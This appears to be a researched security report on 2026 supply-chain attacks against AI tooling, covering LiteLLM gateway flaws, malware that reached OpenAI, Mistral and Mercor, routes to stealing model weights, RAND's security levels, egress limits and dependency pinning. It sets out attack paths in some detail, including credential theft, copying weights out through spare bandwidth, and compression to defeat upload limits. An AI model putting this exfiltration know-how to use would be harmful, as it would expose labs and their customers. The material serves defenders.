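| CVE-2026-59822 | A connection to the gateway | Using tools connected to the gateway | Checked which models were available | By 9 September |

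Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in June. Wiz reports that attackers could combine it with a flaw in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses, to run commands without a login, and that other researchers have linked the combination to the ransomware group Qilin. CISA added flaws in LiteLLM and Starlette on 2 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). LiteLLM's maintainers say the Starlette flaw let outsiders past the login only under three conditions and didn't affect their hosted service.

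The Starlette flaw shows that a gateway's dependencies can expose it even when nobody has tampered with them. It also makes updating quickly important, but some companies delay installing new releases to protect themselves from malicious ones.

### When any account is enough

LiteLLM's maintainers have pointed out that outsiders couldn't use several of the flaws without a valid key. In the example above, however, 40 services have valid keys, and malware on any of them can steal one.

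Researchers at Check Point, a security company, found that any account on an affected gateway could be used to take it over. Woollacott reports that this included read-only accounts. A second flaw let an attacker redirect the gateway's requests to their own server and capture the attached provider keys. Obsidian Security found a similar way for an ordinary user to gain administrator rights and then run code on the server.

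With flaws like these, a thief who steals one virtual key from one service can get everything the gateway holds. The key's limits don't help if the gateway doesn't enforce them. In the formula, *f* rises towards 1 or beyond, and the company would have been better off with 160 separate keys.

Obsidian Security reported the flaws it had found on 19 February, and LiteLLM's release of 25 April completed the repairs, 65 days later. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, says that version 1.83.9 and later are not affected by the two flaws that Check Point described in October. LiteLLM had reached 1.83.10 by 22 April, so the maintainers had fixed those flaws almost six months before the October warnings. The warnings mattered to companies that hadn't updated, but nobody has published a count of those companies.

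Christopher Jess of the security company Black Duck, whom Palmer quotes, calls the Check Point findings familiar failures in application security. The mistakes are ordinary, such as a missing permission check or too much trust in input. They do more harm here because the gateway stores credentials.

### Are other gateways safer?

Besides LiteLLM, Amazon's list of targets names the gateways One API, New API, Veloera and Sub2API, along with tools for building AI applications, such as Dify and Langflow, which store provider keys in their settings. The agents knew how to bypass the login in the One API family. According to a report that Digital Matters cites, no fixed version had been announced as of mid-November. LiteLLM, by contrast, had fixed the flaws on CISA's list.

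There is less evidence about gateways that might be better. Médéric Hurier's *LiteLLM is the known option. agentgateway is the open one* compares LiteLLM with agentgateway, an open-source competitor, for a customer. Hurier based the recommendation on two findings: most of the controls the customer would need next required a paid LiteLLM license, and critical security problems kept coming back.

LiteLLM has a long record of flaws partly because so many people have examined it. Wiz, Check Point, Obsidian Security, Veria Labs and Trail of Bits all looked for flaws in LiteLLM in 2026, and it pays outside researchers who report serious ones. A gateway with few published flaws may be well built, or fewer people may have examined it. Nobody seems to have run the same tests on several gateways to find out which explanation is right.

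Paying another company to relay requests doesn't remove the risk either. Obsidian Security warns against unknown resellers of cheap model access, who can read or alter everything that passes through them.

### What can reduce the risk?

Keeping the gateway off the public internet takes little effort and would have stopped most of the attacks above, including the SQL injection attempts and Amazon's key-hunting agents. Clark writes that exposing an AI gateway directly to the internet is no longer defensible as a default. Taking the gateway off the internet doesn't help against a malicious release, which arrives through the company's own updates, or against malware on a service that is allowed to connect to the gateway.

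A company could give each team its own gateway with its own keys. If five teams each run eight of the company's 40 services, an intruder at one gateway gets a fifth of the access. The company then has 20 provider keys instead of 4, and five servers to update instead of one. Clark warns that application teams often set up these gateways outside the normal security review, so five neglected gateways could be worse than one good one. A malicious release could also reach all five at once, unless the teams update on different days.

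Separate accounts at each provider let a company set a lower spending limit for each team. If each of the five teams has its own account at each of the four providers, with a monthly limit of $1,000 per account, a thief who takes over one team's gateway can spend at most $4,000 a month. If the teams instead share one gateway, with a single account at each provider limited to $5,000 a month, the thief can spend up to $20,000. The gateway's keys should also only be able to run models. An Anthropic key with administrator rights, like the ones Clark describes, gives a thief powers that a gateway doesn't need to forward requests. Neither measure protects the conversations that pass through the gateway.

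A secrets manager stores credentials and releases them only to approved programs. If the gateway fetches its provider keys from one, a thief who copies the gateway's database doesn't get them, which helps against attacks like the one in April. It doesn't stop someone who can run code on the gateway, because the program has to hold the key in memory to use it. On Wiz's decoys, attackers read the master key from the running program because it wasn't in any file. The gateway should also be able to fetch only its own keys, or an intruder could use it to collect the company's other secrets.

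Companies that buy models through Amazon's Bedrock or a similar cloud service can give the gateway a cloud role instead of a stored key. A stolen copy of the role's temporary credentials soon stops working, but an intruder on the gateway still has whatever access the role gives.

KBI Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes an Amazon server called LiteLLM-Proxy that the security company Darktrace saw mining cryptocurrency on 12 June 2026. The server's role had access to Bedrock, so an intruder could have tried to use AI models there without finding a key. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), called a gateway with broad cloud permissions "a control point for AI operations". Shriki and Cohen also found that someone with administrator access to LiteLLM could use a request-forwarding feature to steal the server's cloud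 credentials. LiteLLM doesn't count this as a flaw and hasn't changed it, so the main protection is limiting the role's permissions.

A service that uses one model from one provider gains little from a routing library. It can send ordinary web requests straight to the provider and avoid the library and its dependencies. LiteLLM itself calls Mistral this way, without Mistral's client library, so the malicious `mistralai` release in May didn't affect it. However, the developers have to write and maintain the code that handles each provider's format, errors and changes, which soon becomes tedious with four providers. The service also needs its own provider key again and loses the gateway's budget and logs.

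A company can combine the two by having its services send plain web requests to a gateway. The services then need neither LiteLLM nor a provider key, and only the people who run the gateway have to worry about each new LiteLLM release.

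## Can a malicious package lead to the theft of model weights?

A malicious package could lead to the theft of model weights, but there seems to be no public case so far. The companies that have described their losses from the 2026 attacks mention credentials, source code and personal data, but not weights. Credentials on a developer's laptop usually give access to a company's code, and a leading AI lab should have several more barriers in front of its weights. A smaller company that keeps a private model on a hosting service may protect it with only a single token.

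### How have weights leaked before?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) reports at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cites news reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Meta had sent its weights to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak seems to have involved malware.

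Two incidents in 2026 came closer to the leading labs' secrets, also without a malicious package. In April, a group of unauthorized users reportedly got access through an outside supplier to Mythos, a model Anthropic had kept from the public (Davies, 2026). They could use the model, but Anthropic could still shut them out. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) describes how security researchers reached OpenAI's internal code in June through an outdated open-source component and reported the problem to the company.

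Weight theft matters only when developers keep a model's weights private. Most leading Chinese models have public weights, according to the commentary *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

### OpenAI after Axios and TanStack

Malicious packages reached OpenAI twice in six weeks. On 31 March 2026, an automated job that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran one of the malicious Axios releases. The job had access to OpenAI's signing certificate. Macs use these certificates to check who made an app, so anyone who stole it could have tried to pass off malware as ChatGPT.

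OpenAI (2026) concluded in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* that the malware probably didn't get the certificate, partly because of when it ran and when the job received the certificate. The company replaced the certificate anyway and gave Mac users until 8 May to update their apps. It blamed two settings in the job, which identified code by a movable tag instead of an exact version and had no waiting period before accepting new releases.

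On 11 May the TanStack worm infected the devices of two OpenAI employees. Both could read some of the company's internal code repositories, and the malware searched those repositories for credentials. OpenAI (2026) says in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* that the attackers took "only limited credential material" from the repositories and no other code or information. The affected repositories held signing certificates for OpenAI's Windows, macOS, iOS and Android apps, so the company began replacing them. The Hacker News (2026) noted that this was the second replacement for Mac users in about two months.

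OpenAI says it confirmed that nothing except credentials left the repositories. It says only that it found no evidence of compromise to customer data, production systems or intellectual property, which would include weights. An outside forensics firm helped investigate, but the published conclusions are OpenAI's own. They are plausible, since the malware was built to collect credentials and OpenAI saw no later use of the stolen ones.

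After the Axios incident, OpenAI had sped up work on waiting periods and on checking where new packages came from. It was introducing these measures in stages, and the two infected devices didn't have the new settings, which the company says would have blocked the download. Six weeks was not long enough for OpenAI to reach every device, even though it had the money and a recent reason to hurry.

### What did Mistral lose?

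The TanStack worm also reached a Mistral developer's device. Soon afterwards, TeamPCP advertised about 450 of the company's internal repositories, roughly 5 GB, for $25,000. The group said the files covered training, fine-tuning, testing and running models. It said it would sell them to only one buyer, and would publish everything if nobody paid within a week.

Mistral confirmed part of this. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, it said the attackers had compromised a code management system. It said the affected data was not part of its core code, and that its hosted services, user data, and research and testing environments were safe. Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May, having found no effect on its wider infrastructure.

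The figure of 450 repositories comes from the thieves. Their sale offer listed plausible repository names but included no sample files or technical proof, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*. TechRadar nevertheless reports the theft of 450 repositories as fact.

On 17 September, someone again offered Mistral source code for sale on a criminal forum. The company denied any intrusion, according to *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026). The code closely resembled the May material, according to *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026). That supports Mistral's denial but also suggests that the seller in May had genuine material.

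Even if the whole archive was genuine, it was too small to contain a large model. At two bytes per parameter, 5 GB can hold 2.5 billion parameters, and large models have tens or hundreds of billions. The code could still help a thief who later got the weights elsewhere. RAND points out that running stolen weights takes computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture. A company's code for running its models would probably reveal the architecture.

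### Mercor and the four-terabyte claim

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It was the first organization to publicly acknowledge a breach caused by the March LiteLLM attack, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to hold about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 GB of source code.

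Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include workplace messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) also mentions unconfirmed online reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects. Mercor didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about the group's claims, and its spokesperson didn't immediately respond to The Record about them either, according to Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. Meta paused its work with the company, according to WIRED reporting cited in TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026).

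Mercor published its findings on 25 June. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to the people affected, says that the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. A separate update (Mercor, 2026) says that the breach affected sensitive information about only a "very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It says the effect on customers' information was also very limited, because many customers work on their own platforms. Neither document says how much data the intruder took, so the only source for the figure of four terabytes is still the extortionist.

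If the claim is true, the thieves took more data than the weights of many large models contain. Transferring four terabytes in six days takes an average speed of about 62 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections. The size of a model's weights is therefore a weak defence unless someone limits or monitors the traffic leaving the company.

### From a developer's laptop to the weights

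If malware on an engineer's laptop at an AI lab steals the login for the lab's code repositories, the thief can read the code and perhaps find more credentials in it. They still have to solve several problems to get the weights.

The weights should be on a separate network that a developer's laptop can't reach directly. RAND recommends keeping them only on servers and limiting the number of copies, so that security staff can monitor every place that holds one. A thief who has taken over the laptop then needs the account of someone with permission to use the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have that permission. Some thought weights couldn't be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, and others thought cutting it that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

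A thief who takes over an account with access to the weights might still be unable to copy them. A lab can make its staff work through software that lets them run or study a model without copying the file, and can require several people to approve anything riskier. This stops a thief who has one person's credentials, but it may not stop one like LiteLLM's October attacker, who held two engineers' tokens as well as the owner's. Approval is much harder to fake if each person has to press a button on a physical device and no single administrator can remove the requirement.

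A malicious package can avoid most of these barriers if a lab installs it on a machine that already uses the weights. The programs that train and run models load the weights into memory, where the package may be able to read them without a stolen login or anyone's approval. The thief then only has to get the weights out. The PyTorch attack of December 2022 could have put malware on such machines, but that malware uploaded only small files.

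For this reason, RAND says code with access to the weights should use as little outside software as possible, all of it well established and highly trusted. It also recommends confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps data encrypted while a program is using it. That protects the weights from other software on the machine, but probably not from a malicious package inside the protected program.

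RAND lists 38 ways of attacking weights. One is to compromise software that a lab builds into its own code, which is how the Axios and TanStack malware reached OpenAI. Another is to compromise a supplier that holds a lab's information, as Mercor may have. Experts gave very different estimates of how feasible supply chain attacks were. RAND counted an attack as successful only if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so infecting a random company device with no useful permissions wouldn't qualify. OpenAI's infected devices had some useful permissions, but the company says these gave access only to code repositories.

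### RAND's five security levels

RAND used published evidence and interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5. People in the field now commonly use these levels to describe how well a lab protects its weights. Each level is named for the attackers it should stop and includes the measures of the levels below it. The table lists some of the measures.

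| Level | Attackers it should stop | Protection for the weights | Rules for outside software |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary commercial security | Check its reputation before using it |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Weights stay on servers, and the lab logs sensitive access | Review suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted access, with approval by several people | Keep an inventory, and expect suppliers to be as secure as the lab |
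| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on outgoing data | Run only approved programs, and meet SLSA Level 3 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network | Use only the lab's own software or an extremely reliable source |

SLSA is a published scale for how well a software project protects and documents the way it builds its releases.

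By these definitions, TeamPCP looks like an SL3 attacker. Defending against the North Korean group behind the Axios attack might require SL4, although the group was after money and showed no known interest in weights. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was impossible to achieve with existing technology and that some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop. The SL5 Task Force has since been working to turn SL5 into a standard that companies can adopt, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

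### How long does it take to copy a model?

The minimum time to send a file depends on its size and the speed of the connection:

*seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second*

A 2-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits, which take about 4.4 hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. If the lab limits the connection to 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes about 18.5 days.

| What the thief copies | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
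|---|---|---|
| API key of 200 characters | Almost instantly | Almost instantly |
| Small private model, 14 GB | About 2 minutes | About 3 hours |
| Large model, 2 TB | About 4.4 hours | About 18.5 days |

An egress limit, a cap on how fast data can leave, does almost nothing to protect API keys but can give a lab's security staff days to notice the theft of a large model. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt suggested that a strict enough limit might keep the weights safe even if an attacker completely controlled the servers running the model. The limit would have to be enforced somewhere else, such as in network hardware, because malware that controls a server can change that server's settings.

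Limiting how much data can leave the servers that hold a model's weights is difficult because those servers also have to send answers to customers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues roughly estimate in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is also about a terabyte. A limit high enough to let that much text out would delay the theft of the model by only about a day.

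A commenter on the same post objected that people would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. This is a good objection because a thief who wants to stay hidden can use only the capacity that customers leave free. Suppose customers need 1 terabyte a day and the lab sets the limit at 1.2. Copying a 2-terabyte model with the spare 0.2 terabytes a day would take ten days. A thief who didn't mind being noticed could use the whole limit and finish in about 40 hours, but customers would get nothing during that time.

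The lab could set a lower limit on outbound data if it compressed text before sending it. If compression cut the data sent to customers to a fifth, the limit could fall to 0.24 terabytes a day. The quiet theft would then take 50 days, and the conspicuous one more than eight.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could cut the transfer time for stolen weights from months to days by compressing them, so an upload limit needs to be well below the level that looks safe for the full-sized file.

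RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits of this kind. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Who is right probably depends partly on what the machines are used for. A server that only answers customers sends out a fairly predictable amount of text. A 10-megabit limit would be much more disruptive for researchers who move models and large datasets between systems every day.

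### Private models on hosting services

Most companies with private models are not frontier labs. Many take a public model, train it further on their own data and keep the result on a hosting service such as Hugging Face, where anyone with a suitable token can download it.

The October LiteLLM malware collected Hugging Face tokens. If one of them belonged to an engineer whose company kept a private 7-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, the thief could download all 14 gigabytes in about two minutes on a fast connection. An egress limit on the company's network wouldn't slow the download, because the files would go directly from Hugging Face to the thief. The company might find the download if it checked Hugging Face's records.

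Stealing a fine-tuned version of a public model could cause a smaller loss than stealing a frontier model, since the thief could have downloaded the original for free. But the extra training may have cost a lot of money, and a model sometimes reveals parts of its training data. A hospital or bank could care more about exposing that data than about losing the weights.

The company can limit the damage by giving each token access only to the models its user needs, and by not keeping tokens for finished models on laptops. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the October tokens to copy a private model. That is weak reassurance, because a model keeps working after it is copied, so its owner has little reason to investigate.

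### What do labs promise, and can anyone check?

Several leading labs publish frameworks that link a model's dangerous abilities to the security it needs. The stricter protections Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 included two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outgoing data. Anthropic aimed the security measures mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers. Rinberg and another group of colleagues also say Anthropic has adopted upload limits to protect its weights. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly and recommends higher ones for more dangerous abilities.

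These commitments are about models, and a company can make its promises about outside packages elsewhere. OpenAI did so in its incident statements, where it described waiting periods, better protection for the credentials in its build pipeline, and software to check the origin of new packages.

In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier labs were somewhere between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3, with the most advanced perhaps doing some SL4 work. The speaker added that none of this was public. If the guess is right, the labs have roughly the defences RAND recommends against a group like TeamPCP, but fall short of what it recommends against the leading state-backed groups.

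Labs have a good reason to say little, since details of their defences would help attackers. RAND proposed its levels partly so that companies and governments could discuss security in common terms. That works best at the lower levels, where the experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on what a lab should do. They disagreed about SL4 and SL5, with some thinking that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker and others that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A lab could therefore carry out every SL4 measure RAND lists and still not convince some of those experts that it had reached SL4.

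It is also hard to tell whether a company has fully put a policy into practice. On 10 May, OpenAI could truthfully have said that it was introducing waiting periods for new packages. An auditor would have found the gap that the worm used a day later only by asking which devices already had the waiting periods and then checking some of the others.

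## How much do pinned versions and waiting periods protect?

Pinning fixes which version of a dependency a build may install, and a waiting period blocks releases younger than a set age. Either would have kept most users from installing the malicious LiteLLM releases of 2026, because PyPI withdrew them within a few hours. Both also delay security fixes, and many developers who think they have pinned their software have left part of it free to change.

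### What can an attacker still change?

Several kinds of pin rely on a hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the hash, so an installer that has the right hash can reject an altered copy.

| How the developer names the software | Example | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Version range | LiteLLM 1.64.0 or later | Everything, each time the project publishes a release |
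| Exact version | LiteLLM 1.106.2 | The packages that LiteLLM needs, and the file itself if a mirror or cache serves an altered copy |
| Lockfile with hashes | Every package, each with its version and hash | Nothing, until someone updates the lockfile |
| Container tag | `latest` | Everything, whenever the image's owner moves the tag |
| Container digest | The hash of one image | Nothing |
| Build step fixed to a commit | The identifier of one state of the step's code | Any software that the step downloads while it runs |

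Pinning an exact version covers only the named package. On 21 October, a developer who installed exactly DSPy 3.2.1 could still have received the malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0, because DSPy sets no maximum LiteLLM version.

A lockfile closes this gap by listing the transitive dependencies too. PyPI recommends one for every application and names uv, pip-compile and pipenv as tools that produce it. It warns that `pip freeze`, which many Python developers use for this, records package names and versions but not hashes.

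Lockfiles protected people from the March attack because they named an older version. The hashes in a lockfile would not have stopped the attack by themselves. Hopper (2026), in *LiteLLM Got Owned, and Your Dependencies Might Be Next*, points out that the attackers uploaded real files to PyPI, so the files had valid hashes there. A developer who created a lockfile while the malware was available would have recorded the malicious file as the correct one.

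Pinning a build step to a version tag doesn't fix which code runs, because the tag can be moved. When attackers moved 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's ready-made build step, pipelines that named a specific version got the attackers' code anyway. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that four days later they used a compromised service account to do the same to all 35 tags of the step for KICS, Checkmarx's scanner. A pipeline that named the step by its commit would have kept running the old code, because a commit's identifier depends on its contents. PyPI recommends commits over tags for this reason.

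Pinning a build step doesn't pin the software it downloads. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) explains that LiteLLM's own scanning script installed the newest version of Trivy without checking its hash. LiteLLM then pinned Trivy to version 0.69.3, the last one before the malicious release. The new commands still don't check a hash, so LiteLLM was trusting that nobody would replace that file on Trivy's GitHub page.

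### Which LiteLLM users did pins protect?

In March, LiteLLM's official container image protected users who hadn't pinned versions themselves, because the image used fixed dependency versions. According to LiteLLM's notice, someone who built their own image on 24 March with a plain `pip install litellm` could have got the malware.

In October the official image was malicious, so only a pin set by the user could help. Tags such as `latest` pointed to it, because LiteLLM's releases routinely move them to the newest image. People who use these tags therefore accept each new image in advance. When LiteLLM published version 1.99.1, a container-only release with a single fix, it noted that `latest` and `main-stable` now pointed to that version.

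Users who had pinned an older image by its digest kept that image throughout the attack. Cornelißen reports that the previous version, 1.106.2, and the two test versions of 1.107.0 were unaffected. After the attack, The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) passed on the advice to pin 1.106.2 by its digest.

From download figures in March, PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned and fetched the newest version. In its incident report, PyPI counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before the quarantine. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, or about 258,000 over the same period. (The security company lilMONSTER attributes the 119,000 downloads to LiteLLM and telnyx together.)

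The other half or so probably had pins, and FutureSearch's breakdown by installer supports this. It counted 32,464 downloads of version 1.82.8, of which 23,142 came through pip and 8,901 through uv. Downloads of safe versions came more often through uv, which creates a lockfile in its normal project workflow. The comparison is only suggestive, because people who choose uv may also be more careful in other ways.

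### How likely was an unpinned build to get the malware?

Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI for about 103 minutes. A day has 1,440 minutes, so a pipeline that installs the newest LiteLLM once a day, at a random time, had about a 7% chance of fetching it. For a company with *n* such pipelines that run at independent times, the chance that at least one fetched it is:

*1 − (1 − minutes available ÷ 1,440)ⁿ*

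With 20 pipelines, this comes to about 77%. The table applies the same formula to other releases, assuming the company uses the package without pinning its version.

| Malicious release | Time on PyPI | One daily build | At least one of 20 daily builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent-framework, November | 39 minutes | 3% | 42% |
| LiteLLM, October | 103 minutes | 7% | 77% |
| LiteLLM, March | 152 minutes | 11% | 89% |
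| telnyx, March | 222 minutes | 15% | 96% |

Even if the registry responds quickly, a company with many pipelines is still badly exposed. A pipeline that built every hour was certain to fetch the October release.

Real builds follow working hours or fixed schedules, which changes their risk. The October release was available from 13:40 to 15:23 in Germany, so a German pipeline that built once at a random time between 9:00 and 17:00 had a 21% chance of fetching it. In California it was before dawn, so a pipeline with the same working hours would have missed it. If a company starts all 20 of its pipelines at the same fixed time, there is a 7% chance that they all fetch the malware and a 93% chance that none does.

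A lockfile lowers the chance of installing a malicious release because only updates can bring in a new release. If a developer updates the lockfile once in 30 days, the chance of doing so during a 103-minute window is about 0.24%. For 20 projects that update separately at that rate, the chance that at least one updates during the window is under 5%.

Automation can undo much of this benefit. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for keeping dependencies current, checks for new versions and proposes changes to a project's files. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) cites research that found 56.2% of the update schedules in Dependabot settings were daily, and that other automated tools merged about 8% of Dependabot's proposals. A project that checks daily and merges without human review is nearly as exposed as one with no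 lockfile.

### Why do so many packages leave their version ranges open?

By FutureSearch's widely repeated figure, 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM allowed the March malware. FutureSearch used PyPI's public data to compare each package's version requirement with the two malicious releases.

The largest group, 1,388 packages, set a minimum version but no maximum. Another 283 accepted any version, and 383 set a maximum that still allowed the malware, such as "below 2.0". Only 74 set a maximum low enough to exclude it, and 209 required one exact, safe version.

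Open version ranges are mostly deliberate. If one library requires exactly LiteLLM 1.80.0 and another requires exactly 1.81.5, pip can't install both versions in the same environment, so an application can't use the two libraries together. Developers who publish libraries therefore have good reason to accept many versions. A maximum like "below 2.0" is meant to avoid updates that break the library, and doesn't block a malicious update within the permitted range.

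A library's lockfile fixes only the versions that the library's own developers install. Someone who installs the published library gets the newest dependency versions its requirements allow, so the developer of the final application has to pin those versions, often for packages they have never heard of.

DSPy shows how hard it is for a popular library to keep to a narrow range of dependency versions. Its developers quickly pinned LiteLLM after the March attack, according to CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool*. By release 3.2.1, in May, the LiteLLM version requirement was open again.

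The 88% figure is based on version requirements, so it doesn't measure how many applications installed the malware. An application with an older lockfile was safe even if its libraries allowed the malicious version. FutureSearch also counts each package once, so a package with no users has the same weight as DSPy.

### How does a waiting period work?

If a developer with a seven-day wait had installed LiteLLM at noon UTC on 21 October, the installer would have checked each release's upload time in the registry and picked the newest one at least seven days old. It would have skipped version 1.107.0, which was twenty minutes old. PyPI withdrew that version long before 28 October, when it would have been old enough to install. The attacker could not have avoided the wait by backdating the release, because the registry records the upload time.

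The main installers for Python and JavaScript all offer such a setting now:

| Tool | Support for waiting periods |
|---|---|
| pip | A fixed cut-off date since version 26.0. PyPI announced a relative wait, such as "3 days", for 26.1 |
| uv | A relative wait, for one project or the whole machine |
| npm | A setting added in the recent wave of security features |
| pnpm | Since version 10.16 (September 2025), with exemptions for trusted packages |
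| Yarn | Since version 4.10.0 (September 2025), with exemptions for approved packages |
| Dependabot | Since July 2025, for many programming languages as well as containers and build steps |

The entries for pnpm and Yarn come from a list by Willison. Renovate, a competitor of Dependabot, had a similar option as early as 2019, but it was meant to prevent broken builds. npm let developers withdraw a release within 72 hours, which could break the build of a project that had already updated to it.

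PyPI recommends setting the wait for the whole machine, so that it applies to every install. This matters for AI developers because some of their tools install packages without being asked. A project's lockfile would not have covered the tool server that Cursor started on the FutureSearch engineer's laptop in March, but a machine-wide wait would have if the program launching the server followed the same settings.

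Waiting periods and pins protect against different attacks. A waiting period doesn't help when a tag is moved, because the pipeline requests a version it already uses and no new release appears. According to Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns*, a waiting period would have kept people from installing the malicious LiteLLM and Axios releases in the March 2026 attacks, but would not have protected them from Trivy's moved tags.

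### How many projects use one?

Tanaka and colleagues found 1,462 active projects with a working Dependabot setup among the 10,000 most-starred on GitHub. Of these, 135 (about 9%) adopted a waiting period between July 2025 and April 2026. The study ends a month after the Axios attack, so it probably misses much of the response to the attacks of 2026.

Security was a motive for adopting a waiting period in 83 of the 92 cases where the researchers could find a motive. It was the only motive in 75 cases, and in 43 of those the developers were responding to a warning from a linter, a program that checks files for known mistakes. Few adopters adjusted the finer settings, and 64.3% of those with a general delay chose seven days.

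These results suggest that a default setting would reach far more people than advice does. During the study, Dependabot treated a missing waiting period as zero days, so projects had to opt in. One project's developers tried to set a four-day wait but got the name of the setting slightly wrong, and the line stayed in their file without delaying any updates.

Large companies also need time to switch the setting on everywhere, as OpenAI found when the TanStack worm reached two devices without it.

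### How many past attacks would a wait have stopped?

In November 2025, security engineer William Woodruff argued for waiting periods, or "cooldowns", saying they stop most attackers but not all (Willison, 2025). He based this on ten supply chain attacks, eight of which had a window of less than a week, according to *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026).

Ten attacks is a small sample, but the 2026 attacks fit the same pattern. The malicious releases of LiteLLM, telnyx, Axios, `mistralai` and agent-framework were all available for less than four hours, so a one-day wait would have been enough to avoid any of them. A longer wait helps with attacks that take longer to discover, but it means running older software.

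LiteLLM's experience with Trivy supports the longer wait. The attackers published the malicious Trivy release on 19 March, and LiteLLM's pipeline ran it on 24 March, if Snyk's date for the theft is right. A three-day wait, the length PyPI uses as its example, would have run out by then, but a seven-day wait would have kept LiteLLM's publishing token safe.

All these counts leave out attacks that nobody has noticed. For example, *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 12 incidents between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions. It includes an incident only if an advisory or postmortem names those versions. Such collections probably also over-represent attacks that someone caught quickly, so the true share that a seven-day wait would stop is likely below eight in ten, though nobody can say by how much.

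Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* criticizes waiting periods because some malware can outlast any wait, either by delaying its attack or by looking normal until it reaches the right target. The article calls time "a pretty weak proxy" for trust. Sonatype sells other ways of screening packages, but it is right that a release's age proves nothing about its contents.

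However, a thief who delays the malware's activation for two weeks gives researchers two weeks to find it in a public file, and maintainers the same two weeks to notice a release they didn't make. The attackers of 2026 acted immediately, perhaps because they expected to be caught within hours.

### Does someone have to install the malware first?

Critics of waiting periods say that if everyone waited seven days to install a new release, nobody would discover malware in it until the eighth day. The March attack seems to support them. FutureSearch's engineer found the malware because a bug in it exhausted the laptop's memory. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and suggests that without the bug, the attack could have gone unnoticed for days or weeks.

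A seven-day wait would not have helped against the xz backdoor of 2024, which was discovered about five weeks after the first affected release. The attacker had spent a long time gaining the trust of the maintainer of xz, a compression tool used throughout Linux. Someone running a test version of Debian, a Linux system, found the backdoor because logins had become slower. A participant in a discussion of Woodruff's proposal, *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, concluded that "we got lucky there".

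But researchers can examine a release without being its victims. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes an automatic scanner that its developers ran on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. The scanner found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised about two false alarms a day for a person to check. This shows that scanning on this scale is practical. The result is weaker evidence about attacks like LiteLLM's, because most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, and a few altered lines in a large, genuine package may be harder to spot.

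Scanners can also miss new techniques. Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* notes that the company's open-source scanner, GuardDog, and similar tools detect malware only when they have rules for the signs a particular attacker leaves.

The 2026 attacks offer better evidence on altered releases. An outside researcher spotted the TanStack attack from an unusual dependency in the published packages. PyPI's automatic system quarantined the telnyx project after reports from trusted researchers, but nearly two hours passed between the first report and the quarantine. Maintainers can also notice an unexpected release under their own name, even if nobody has installed it.

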